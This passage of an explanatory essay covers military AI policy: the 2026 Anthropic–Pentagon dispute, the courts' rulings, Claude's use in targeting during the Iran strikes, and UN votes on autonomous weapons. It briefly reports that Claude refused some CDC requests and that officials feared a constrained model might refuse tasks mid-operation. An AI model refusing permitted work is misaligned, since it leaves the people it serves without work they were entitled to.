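Heidy Khlaaf, who worked at the cybersecurity firm Trail of Bits when OpenAI changed its policy, objected for a different reason. She had warned about military use in a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers. She told The Intercept that the new policy put legality ahead of safety, since developing weapons and fighting wars are often lawful. She expected errors and biases in language models to make military operations less precise and increase civilian deaths. Better models could resolve much of her objection but would increase Tegmark's worry.

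Many other safety researchers took no clear public position on these contracts. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* shares a news report that attributes the companies' interest in defense to "strategic and fiscal reasons", but the report doesn't show what the forum's readers thought. Some people may have said nothing because they approved, and others because they considered the contracts unimportant next to AGI or wanted to stay on good terms with a company where friends worked. We can't tell from their silence alone how common each reason was.

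### The answer to the careful supplier, and what each side predicted

Disarmament advocates answer that one company's care protects people only while that company stays careful and the army keeps buying from it. A law would apply to every supplier and to the army. Google's pledge lasted less than seven years, and many weapons stay in use much longer than that. Stop Killer Robots would add that its moral objection to machines that target people also applies to a careful company's products.

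This is a persuasive case for a law, but it is less helpful on what a company should do before one exists. Diplomats had already spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons without agreeing on a treaty. A company can also sell to the military while supporting binding limits on itself. In 2026, Tegmark praised Anthropic and OpenAI for their stated limits but insisted, in a Future of Life Institute statement, that people's safety should not depend on a company's internal policy.

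The companies predicted that their work would protect soldiers, deter enemies and help democracies keep their lead. Human Rights Watch predicted a "race to the bottom". Stop Killer Robots expected more systems like Lavender and Gospel and warned of a destabilizing arms race that would make it easier to go to war. These forecasts don't entirely conflict, because the same models could protect a base from drones and help an air force bomb more people.

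Human Rights Watch's position and the careful supplier argument do conflict over whether a company's limits would hold. If Human Rights Watch was right, companies would keep loosening their rules to match less cautious competitors. If the careful supplier argument was right, at least one company would refuse the Pentagon something important and still influence how it used AI. Anthropic had the chance to show this in early 2026.

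## What did the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon reveal?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for every lawful purpose, and by October the Pentagon had replaced Claude. Anthropic kept two limits on Claude's use but lost whatever influence they gave it over the military's use of AI. Court filings also showed that Anthropic had never been able to check whether the Pentagon respected those limits.

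### The ultimatum

The dispute began in fall 2025, when the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its website of AI tools for staff, and told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes in detail what followed. Anthropic's rules for the military already allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The company agreed to give up most of its other restrictions, but not its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

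On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon AI contract. When he met Amodei on 24 February, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of military work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied on 26 February that these threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential. He refused to drop the two limits.

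Defense officials said they did not intend to conduct mass surveillance or deploy autonomous weapons quickly, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. They objected to a private company dictating how the government could use AI, particularly during a race with China. Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later told the court that Anthropic's leaders had expected officers to call the company in real time if they needed an exception. No army would want to make that call during a missile attack. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues more generally that when the military depends on a supplier, the supplier creates uncertainty by reserving control over lawful uses.

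But Anthropic couldn't intervene in an operation. Once Claude was running on military systems, the company couldn't change it, shut it down or read what users typed. A more realistic worry was that Claude might refuse a task because of how Anthropic had trained it. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The Pentagon used a different version, though, and tested each new model before approving it.

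On the afternoon of 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and told military contractors to end all business with the company. He accused Anthropic of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". Two years earlier, Jacobin had accused effective altruists of making American policy too hawkish.

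Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei a draft contract and wrote that they were "very close". It is hard to believe that the Pentagon seriously expected Anthropic to sabotage its systems when it was close to signing a contract with the company.

### How the Pentagon replaced Claude

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of Hegseth's post. The evening before, Sam Altman had told his staff that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines. He wanted a contract that excluded unlawful uses and those "unsuited to cloud deployments", such as domestic surveillance and autonomous offensive weapons. OpenAI also hoped to keep its models off the weapons themselves and to have researchers with security clearances track how the military used the models.

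According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing*, OpenAI agreed to "any lawful use", the term Anthropic had rejected. Amodei told his employees that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater". He was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken his customer, but one of those safeguards, keeping the model in the cloud, is weak. It makes the model hard to use on a drone whose radio link the enemy is jamming. But it does little to prevent mass surveillance, which can run in a data center, and a model in the cloud can still choose targets for a weapon elsewhere.

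Elon Musk's xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms before the deadline, and in May the Pentagon made agreements with further companies. Vincent (2026) reports in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil at the end of August. Smaller companies gained too. *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes generals and wealthy investors suddenly calling defense startups.

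The Pentagon had planned to finish removing Claude by the end of August but needed until about October because Claude was part of so many systems, according to a Korean summary of BBC reporting, 정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*. So Anthropic was hard to replace quickly, but the Pentagon still didn't have to accept its terms.

### A limit that better AI could remove

Amodei gives different reasons for his two exceptions. He says mass domestic surveillance is incompatible with democratic values, and that where it is legal, the law has not caught up with AI. American agencies can already buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a picture of anyone's life. More capable AI would make this problem worse.

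His objection to fully autonomous weapons is mostly that today's AI is too unreliable and that proper oversight doesn't exist yet. He calls partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to the defense of democracy, and says fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon make the fully autonomous weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept. More capable AI would help remove this objection.

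Amodei's position is therefore very different from a ban in principle. Stop Killer Robots would prohibit weapons that target people, even if the weapons never made a mistake. Amodei's rule would allow a reliable weapon with suitable oversight to target enemy soldiers. He doesn't say how reliable it would have to be or who would decide, so the limit might last many years, or Anthropic might lift it after a few good tests.

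Tegmark's statement for the Future of Life Institute, published the day after Amodei's, combines both kinds of objection. He agrees that current AI is too unpredictable for such weapons. He also argues that even effective ones would threaten human dignity, might escalate a conflict by accident, and would spread to terrorists and hostile states. Better engineering would not resolve most of these objections, so he wants a prohibition in the United States and worldwide.

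Amodei's limit on surveillance also protects only Americans, and he supports using AI for lawful foreign intelligence. A human rights group would ask why people in other countries should have less protection from the same system.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had labeled Anthropic a risk under two laws. The company challenged each label in a separate court, winning in San Francisco and losing in Washington.

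| | San Francisco, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal trial court, Judge Rita Lin | Federal appeals court, by two votes to one |
| Law behind the label | A 2010 law on sabotage of national security systems | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Was Anthropic a risk? | No evidence that it would sabotage Claude | The Pentagon had good grounds to think that using Claude was a risk |
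| Was the label retaliation for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Against the first label, Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its systems, including through contractors |

Judge Lin noted that the 2010 law concerns an "adversary" who might sabotage a system. The government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery, and conceded that the model was no riskier than any other AI whose workings nobody fully understands. The government's only remaining claim was that it could no longer trust the company, which it supported by citing Anthropic's criticism in the press. Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic unlawfully for its speech, and without first giving the company a chance to respond.

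The judges in Washington deferred more to the Pentagon on what counted as a risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that AI with too many constraints might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that he had also stressed the unpredictability of such models at the hearing in May. Unpredictability alone is a weak reason for singling out Anthropic, since its competitors' models are unpredictable too. The better reason is that Anthropic also objects to some lawful uses of its unpredictable model. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who had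 criticized Hegseth's decision at the hearing, dissented.

The two rulings contradict each other on Hegseth's motives, but their practical effects are mostly compatible. The Washington court doesn't review Lin's decisions, and it ruled on a different law. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems, but Lin's ruling prevents it from forbidding contractors to use Claude for unrelated work.

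On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases. Congress was also considering a provision in a defense bill that would stop the government from labeling an American company a supply chain risk for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

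Even if Anthropic won completely in court, the Pentagon would not have to accept its two limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI suppliers. In this case, the courts can decide whether the government may punish a company for refusing, but not whether an army should use AI to kill without a person choosing the target.

The punishment may still discourage other companies. Anthropic feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers asked what the government's actions meant for them. A supplier with less money might drop its limits rather than risk the same treatment.

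### What is known about Claude in the Iran strikes

The phase-out left Claude in place during the American campaign against Iran. The military has confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" there and says people made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Claude sorted and analyzed information as part of the Maven targeting system.

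It is not publicly known whether Claude proposed targets itself, ranked targets found by other software, or mainly summarized intelligence for analysts. No public evidence connects an error by Claude to a particular civilian death.

The pace that Späth reported, 1,000 targets in 24 hours, is one every 86 seconds, but it doesn't show how carefully people checked them. If reviewers were always on duty and shared the work equally, a team of 20 would have about 29 minutes each per target, and a team of two would have less than three. The Pentagon has not said how many people reviewed the targets, and they may have approved some before the war.

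Anthropic can't supply the missing facts, because it can't see the military's prompts. Before the blacklisting, one of its executives had asked a software vendor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei assured the Pentagon that Anthropic didn't object to that use, but Michael's memo cited the question as evidence of a "hostile posture". A careful supplier can do little to make sure the military uses its product carefully if it can't see how the product is used and gets into trouble for asking.

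If people chose or approved each target, Claude's work in Iran did not break Anthropic's rule on autonomous weapons, and the rule allowed the kind of targeting that rights groups were condemning.

### Who sided with Anthropic

Before the deadline, employees of Google and OpenAI signed a letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their executives to resist pressure from the Pentagon. The Pentagon would have struggled to replace Claude if every leading company had refused the same terms, but xAI had already accepted them, and OpenAI soon reached its own deal. In April more than 560 Google employees asked their chief executive to keep the company's AI out of classified military operations. Google continued to work with the Pentagon, whereas in 2018 a much larger revolt had made it give up Project Maven.

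Tegmark praised Anthropic and OpenAI on 27 February, the day of OpenAI's deal. The timing shows why he asked lawmakers to turn the two red lines into law rather than rely on a company's word.

Human Rights Watch used the dispute to argue for a treaty. It considered the Pentagon's rejection of Anthropic's limits a clear sign that the United States was unlikely to keep meaningful safeguards on weapons. It also noted that Hegseth's January memo had apparently removed a requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Pentagon could reply that refusing a supplier's rule doesn't mean it plans to do what the rule forbids. But if it dropped its own rule too, outsiders have little except its assurances to rely on. A treaty would address that problem only if the United States joined, and it would not cover domestic surveillance.

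In court, Anthropic had support from people who rarely agree. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology filed a joint brief. Retired military officers, Catholic theologians and 149 former judges also filed briefs, as did a group that included Saif Khan, who had helped design the 2022 chip controls. The Clearinghouse lists one brief for the Pentagon, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute. Most of Anthropic's supporters could back the company because they thought the government had abused its power, whether or not they agreed about autonomous weapons.

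Rights groups also told the court that neither the Pentagon nor Anthropic should set the rules. Their position is better than the one either side took in the negotiations. A company's executives have no democratic mandate to decide how an army fights, but "any lawful use" is a weak limit where the law is out of date, as Amodei says it is on surveillance. Congress could update the law without giving a supplier a veto.

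### The June statement on kill chains

Access Now and 136 other organizations, including Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, published the *Joint statement on AI in warfare* on 15 June. They asked companies to stop supplying AI for choosing human targets, even if a person approves each attack, and to withhold language models from other military decision-making until meaningful human control and real accountability are possible. They asked states to stop using AI in targeting and to disclose how they already use it.

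These demands go well beyond the proposed treaty on autonomous weapons, which would not restrict most decision support systems. They are close to Ray Acheson's call to prohibit all military AI, and both Acheson and WILPF signed them.

The signatories argue that a "human in the loop" is not a sufficient safeguard because someone who approves machine suggestions at high speed may stop judging them. Software can also make a guess look objective, and it lets officers and programmers blame each other when the guess is wrong. The signatories quote Amodei's admission that AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, but they say errors are only part of their concern.

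They are less clear about whether better technology could change their minds. They write that safeguards cannot work "at present", which sounds like Amodei's argument about reliability. But they also say that a decision to kill must never be reduced to accepting or rejecting an AI system's recommendation, which is an objection of principle.

The argument is strong when a reviewer has a few seconds, as people using Israel's Lavender system reportedly did, but weaker when the reviewer has half an hour and evidence that doesn't come from the same software. The signatories also say AI is making war more violent, but their evidence from Iran mostly shows that AI made strikes faster. To show that AI made the strikes deadlier for civilians, they would need to compare the campaign with how the same air force would have fought without it.

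An army could also get around companies' refusal by running open-weight models on its own computers. The demand that states stop using AI in targeting would cover those models too, but the states that use AI targeting most are the least likely to agree.

Of the 165 individual signatories, more than 50 listed Google or Google DeepMind as their employer, seven listed OpenAI, and none listed Anthropic. They included Alexander Turner, who works on AI alignment at Google DeepMind, and Michael Bąk of AI Safety Asia. All of them signed in a personal capacity.

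The signatories do not include the best-known AI safety organizations, which are the Future of Life Institute, the Center for AI Safety, PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI. This doesn't prove that they disagreed, since nobody has said whether they were asked to sign. Human Rights Watch and PAX, which help lead Stop Killer Robots, did not sign either. Still, the Future of Life Institute's absence fits its policy. Tegmark wants AI in lethal decisions to be under meaningful human control, while the signatories think such control is not possible with today's systems.

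### Which predictions held up

The dispute showed that the argument for a careful supplier was only partly right. Anthropic refused an important customer even under threat, which many critics of the companies would not have expected. But its refusal did not change what the Pentagon could do, because other suppliers accepted terms that Anthropic had rejected.

Having a better model still gave Anthropic some influence. In April, the company showed its new Mythos model to the government, and the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, reportedly began using it. White House officials discussed working with Anthropic weeks after the president had sworn never to do business with it again. The model helped Anthropic keep its access to officials, but it didn't restore the limits on weapons and surveillance.

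Human Rights Watch's prediction of a "race to the bottom" was more accurate. OpenAI and xAI accepted broader military use, and Anthropic itself had been willing to drop most of its restrictions. But competition was only part of the reason. The Pentagon also demanded the same terms from everyone and threatened the company that refused, so a law that restricted only suppliers would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

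Heidy Khlaaf warned in 2024 that OpenAI was putting legality ahead of safety. Two years later, "any lawful use" became the Pentagon's standard for buying AI. A use can be lawful even if the model is bad at it, so the standard doesn't require a supplier or an officer to show that the system works well enough for the task.

The predictions about civilians are harder to judge. Stop Killer Robots expected more systems like Lavender, and the use of Maven in Iran fits that forecast in speed and scale. The companies had said their work would protect soldiers and deter enemies. Neither the Pentagon nor its suppliers have published the data needed to test these claims, such as how often the software was wrong and how often a reviewer overruled it.

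## Does talk of a US–China race undercut a ban on autonomous weapons?

Talk of a US–China race probably makes a treaty on autonomous weapons harder to get, but other obstacles are larger. Russia has opposed a binding treaty more consistently than the United States or China, for reasons that have little to do with the US–China rivalry, and the CCW's consensus rule lets Russia block one by itself. The best evidence that race talk matters is that the United States supported UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI under President Biden and voted against them under President Trump.

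### How race talk could do damage

Talk of a US–China race could affect a treaty whether or not the two countries are racing, because governments act on what they believe. It could do so in four ways.

| Possible effect | What would confirm it |
|---|---|
| Restraint looks like losing, so leaders refuse limits | Governments cite the rival when they refuse; people turn against a treaty after hearing about the race |
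| Officials who want limits lose influence at home | Negotiators report losing arguments because of the race; policy changes when hawks replace them, though the weapons and the proposed text have not changed |
| Distrust makes verification seem hopeless | Governments reject workable inspections because they expect the rival to cheat |
| Money and attention go to winning | Weapons budgets grow because of the rival, while delegations to treaty talks shrink or stay away |

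If talk of a race were the main reason there is no treaty, resistance to one should have begun or hardened after 2017, when the idea of an AI race with China took hold. The United States and China should also be the strongest opponents, and each should cite the other as its reason.

### The UN votes

Austria put forward the first General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, and states have voted on the subject every year since. A resolution goes to the First Committee, which handles disarmament, and then to the full Assembly.

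| Year | First Committee (for–against–abstaining) | Full Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 |

In October 2026 the committee total rose to 163 in favor, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Small changes like this are a poor guide to opinion because some delegations miss votes. In 2024, for example, support grew from 161 in committee to 166 in the General Assembly because five more countries, including Botswana and Grenada, voted yes, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*.

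In 2023 the United States voted for the UN draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, and China abstained. Russia voted no, along with Belarus, India, Mali and Niger, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. In 2024 only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted no. In 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting no, while India changed its vote to yes.

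A yes vote commits a government to very little. The 2025 resolution asked CCW members to finish drafting elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", but did not start any. Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) called this extremely disappointing. A government can also vote for a resolution supporting a treaty it has not joined. According to the United Nations' *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023), China did so that year for both the landmine and cluster munition treaties.

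Support for a binding treaty is therefore smaller than 163 states, though still large. Midway through the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favor (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

### What the Review Conference agreed

The conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked in 2023 for a treaty by the end of 2026, so the treaty's supporters had their last chance there to begin work on one close to that deadline.

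*UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports an account of the talks by Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Rauf said Russia blocked the opening session in a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. He said the delegates never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure, and had to hold the whole week's talks informally.

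Treaty supporters wanted a mandate to negotiate binding rules soon, while the United States had proposed spending five years on a non-binding text. The delegates agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" in 2027 and 2028. The conference's president, Julien Thöni, explained in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate". Rauf says Russia also insisted on removing the words "prohibitions and restrictions".

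Treaty supporters got a timetable of two years instead of five, but the agreement does not settle whether the instrument will be binding or prohibit anything. Thöni still expects the talks to work out which weapons the laws of war forbid and which ones states can regulate, roughly the structure of the two-part treaty. A diplomat quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* said the military powers had put up many obstacles but a binding protocol "remains a possibility".

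Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and Human Rights Watch called it disappointing. Their complaint is fair, since any of the 128 parties can still block the result in 2028. But ending the talks would have been worse for both groups, unless it had persuaded their allies to leave the CCW and negotiate elsewhere.

### The reasons governments give

Diplomats often explain their votes, so readers can check whether they mention the race. The count below covers seven statements in which governments set out reservations about new rules: three from the United States (one from 2023 and two from 2025), three from Russia (2023, 2024 and 2025) and one from India (2025). One American statement and one Russian statement concern military AI in general.

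| Reason | Number of statements | Governments |
|---|---|---|
| The subject belongs in a different or existing forum | 7 | United States, Russia, India |
| Existing law is enough, or needs clarifying before anyone writes new law | 4 | United States, Russia |
| The weapons are useful, or armies need them | 4 | Russia, India |
| National sovereignty or innovation | 1 | United States |
| Competition between the United States and China | 0 | None |

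Russia makes the fullest case against a treaty. In 2023 its delegate told the First Committee that autonomous weapons help with defense, counterterrorism and mine clearance, and can make fewer errors than human operators. Russia opposed a binding instrument and a moratorium. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) repeated most of this and rejected any "artificial prohibitions" on developing or using the weapons.

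The American position in 2023 was milder. The US delegate supported the resolution but said the time was not right to negotiate a binding instrument, because states first had to clarify how the laws of war apply. The United States preferred draft articles it had written with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom. In its *Thematic Discussion on Conventional Weapons* (2025), the Trump administration still backed those articles and called the CCW's expert group the best forum for the subject.

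India (2025) also prefers the CCW, where it hopes to balance "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives". It thanked the resolution's sponsors for accommodating its concerns, which suggests that it changed its vote because they had redrafted the text. American and Chinese leaders were talking about AI at least as much in 2025 as in 2023, so a drop in such talk does not explain the change.

The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because seven statements are a small sample and a great power may not want to tell the UN that it fears falling behind. But governments do sometimes complain about rivals. At the same meeting in 2023, Cuba said it could not give up landmines as long as American hostility continued. In 2025, Russia complained that the military AI resolution promoted an "exclusively Western approach", and Iran said that a few countries must not monopolize the technology,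 according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). None of these complaints was about a race between the United States and China.

### Why the American vote changed

The clearest case of a government hardening its position is the United States in 2025. It voted against the resolution on autonomous weapons and also against one on military AI that resembled a resolution it had supported a year earlier. The 2025 military AI resolution, which mostly arranged three days of informal discussion, passed by 166 votes to 5.

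The US delegation said in its *Explanation of vote* that it would reject all UN efforts "to assert control over AI". It warned that a global regime with power over a critical technology and American soldiers would violate national sovereignty and stifle innovation. In *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, Klare (2025) finds this position consistent with Trump's talk of a race for global dominance and with the technology industry's warnings about international controls.

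That is plausible, but the same document supports another explanation. The delegation also objected to mentions of gender and the UN's development goals in a report on cybersecurity, and to a resolution on environmental standards in disarmament agreements. An administration that distrusts the UN on so many subjects might have voted against these resolutions even if China had no AI industry.

A vote on nuclear weapons supports the same conclusion. In November 2025 the committee approved a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, by 115 votes to 8 with 44 abstentions. It asked the nuclear powers to keep humans in ultimate control of their weapons. The United States voted no, although Biden had accepted almost the same principle in his 2024 understanding with Xi. A year after the vote, according to Bessent, Trump accepted a similar principle in talks with Xi. The Trump administration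 seems readier to accept limits in a private understanding with its main rival than in a UN text. This suggests that fear of China is not its only reason for opposing the UN text, since that fear would more likely have the opposite effect.

The United States also stayed away from the informal discussion in June 2026, Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Race talk and hostility to the UN probably reinforced each other. Officials who already disliked the UN could use the race as a respectable reason to stay away, and those who wanted to win the race had little use for UN meetings.

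### China's narrow ban

China has said since 2018 that it supports a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. It has not offered to stop developing them, and it defines them very narrowly. In papers for the CCW in 2018 and 2022, it listed five basic characteristics of the weapons it considers unacceptable:

- The weapon is lethal.
- No human intervenes or has control at any point while it carries out its task.
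- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and injures regardless of conditions, circumstances and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond what people expect.

A weapon apparently has to meet the whole description to be banned, so a drone that hunts soldiers on its own would fall outside the ban if it had a working off switch. The Russian drones that hit Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 would probably fall outside it too, because they searched for a particular kind of object and are not known to have learned anything new in flight.

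The laws of war already forbid weapons that cannot distinguish between targets, and few generals would want a weapon that nobody can stop. China's ban would therefore prohibit almost nothing that an army plans to buy, and far less than the two-part treaty that the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots want.

Elsa Kania, a researcher on the Chinese military, called China's position on a ban "strategic ambiguity" in 2018. China can present itself as a supporter of a ban while its companies and army keep building drones. The policy makes sense for a country in military competition with the United States, but a country that only wanted good drones and a good reputation might adopt it too.

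American hawks can cite China's narrow definition as proof that Beijing is not serious. The definition might also be a starting point for bargaining, because China accepts that some autonomous weapons should be illegal, whereas Russia sees no need for any new prohibition. Negotiators could find out by proposing a slightly wider definition, such as one that doesn't require the weapon to learn, and seeing whether China agrees.

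### Other explanations for the deadlock

CCW members began discussing autonomous weapons in May 2014, three years before China announced its aim to lead the world in AI. By 2018, Israel, Russia and the United States were already openly opposing negotiations on a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) blames those three countries and India for using the consensus rule to block progress.

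This timing is evidence against race talk as the original cause, but military rivalry could still have been the cause. In 2014 the Pentagon had already announced a plan, the Third Offset Strategy, to use technologies such as autonomy to make up for the growing strength of China and Russia. Some of the American resistance may therefore come from competition with China that began before anyone called it an AI race, and changing how people talk would do little to reduce that resistance.

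Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation" and says they caused most of the year's casualties in Ukraine. An army that has seen this will hesitate to give up autonomous drones, particularly when radio jamming makes human control unreliable. Russia, which is fighting that war, has the strongest reason to keep them available. Israel has used AI heavily in its own wars and has reason to want more of it regardless of China.

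A nearby threat can lead countries to abandon a weapons ban. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland all voted for the 2023 resolution supporting the landmine treaty, but have since decided to leave the treaty because they fear a Russian invasion. India, which abstained on the resolution, argues that countries with long borders have legitimate defensive uses for mines. One of India's long borders is with China, so its own rivalry with China, which is separate from the American one, may also affect its view of autonomous weapons.

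The consensus rule limits how much a change in any one country's attitude can raise the chance of a binding treaty. If the four states Human Rights Watch names each had an even chance of accepting one and decided independently, and every other state agreed, the chance that all four would accept would be 1 in 16, or about 6 percent. If the end of race talk made the United States certain to accept, the chance would double, but only to 12.5 percent. If Russia were certain to refuse, the chance would be zero whatever the United States did.

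The states do not really decide independently. Refusing is easier for Russia when the United States refuses too, because neither is alone. If the United States changed its position, Russia would be isolated and Israel might change its position as well, so the calculation probably understates American influence. Russia has been willing to stand alone, though. In 2023 it cast the only vote against the resolutions on landmines and on cluster munitions.

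### Horowitz's survey experiment

Surveys test more directly whether people see restraint as losing. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, published two survey experiments on Americans in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). Earlier polls had asked people whether they supported autonomous weapons in general, and most did not. Horowitz suspected that the answer depended on the circumstances, so he gave randomly chosen groups different descriptions and compared their answers. Because the groups were random, any differences should come from the descriptions.

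Americans were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were developing them. They were also much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops. This evidence suggests that opposition to the weapons is real but weakens when people think about enemies or their own soldiers.

The experiment supports the idea that race talk increases demand for autonomous weapons. It does not show that race talk reduces support for a treaty, because a treaty would restrict the rival as well. Someone could reasonably want the United States to build the weapons if China has them and also want a treaty under which neither country has them. The officials who negotiate treaties may also react differently from the public.

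The result is also ten years old and predates the war in Ukraine. Later experiments, including those by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, have focused on other influences, such as whether the machine is more accurate than a human operator. Nobody appears to have repeated Horowitz's test with China named as the rival and respondents asked about a treaty. A good version would give one group a news story about an AI race with China and another a story about the same weapons that doesn't mention a race. Both groups would then say whether they supported a treaty binding every country, with and without inspections.

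### Rivals have agreed on limits before

Rivalry sometimes produces arms control, since countries have little reason to limit a friend's weapons. The CCW dates from October 1980, less than a year after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, when relations between Washington and Moscow were very bad.

The nuclear test ban of 1963 shows how fear of war can help rivals reach an arms agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union had come close to nuclear war over Cuba in October 1962. Less than a year later, they and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the air, in space and under water. They left out underground tests, partly because they could not agree on how many inspections each side would allow. The treaty ended most radioactive fallout from testing, but the United States and the Soviet Union went on testing underground and building more warheads.

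Biological weapons are a more ambitious precedent. President Nixon gave up the American program in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The United States already had nuclear weapons and had little to gain from showing poorer countries how to make a cheap alternative. A worldwide ban followed in 1972 despite distrust between the two countries, and it included no inspections. The distrust turned out to be justified, because the Soviet Union signed the ban and secretly built an enormous biological weapons program.

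Nixon's reasoning for renouncing biological weapons in 1969 might also apply to small autonomous drones. The United States and China have expensive ships, aircraft and bases, and cheap swarms would help weaker enemies attack them. Both countries could therefore gain if the weapons did not spread. But each also wants swarms for itself, particularly for a war over Taiwan, whereas American officers in 1969 had little use for biological weapons.

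Treaty supporters also use the idea of a race. The 2025 UN resolution listed "the risk of an emerging arms race" among its reasons for action, and the AI researchers who signed the 2015 letter gave the same reason. They warn that a race endangers everyone, which encourages agreement. Agreement looks like a concession if the aim is for America to win. The Cuban missile crisis made the shared danger believable to American and Soviet leaders. Autonomous weapons have not yet caused a comparable scare between the United States and China, and waiting for one would be reckless.

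### A ban without the great powers

States could also avoid the consensus rule by negotiating outside the CCW, as they did over landmines and cluster munitions. Rauf says the governments most committed to binding rules are increasingly prepared to do this, but that whether it happens depends on what the CCW produces by 2028 and whether the majority is willing to move. In August, before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) told governments that they had other procedural options if they could not agree on a mandate by consensus.

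Talk of a race would have much less effect on whether such a treaty came about, because neither the United States nor China could block it. It might still affect which countries joined. Many of the governments that helped write the American draft articles depend on the United States for their defense, and Washington could tell them that a ban would weaken the alliance against China. But American allies do not always follow the United States. Australia, Britain, Canada and Japan all joined the cluster munitions treaty although the United States stayed out.

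The larger question is how much a treaty would achieve without the countries that make the most advanced autonomous weapons. It could stop its members from buying or hosting these weapons and might discourage investors, but it would not stop Russia from using them in Ukraine. The landmine treaty had more influence on countries that did not join because mines were an old weapon of declining value to rich armies, whereas autonomous weapons are becoming more valuable.

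### How strong is the evidence for each effect?

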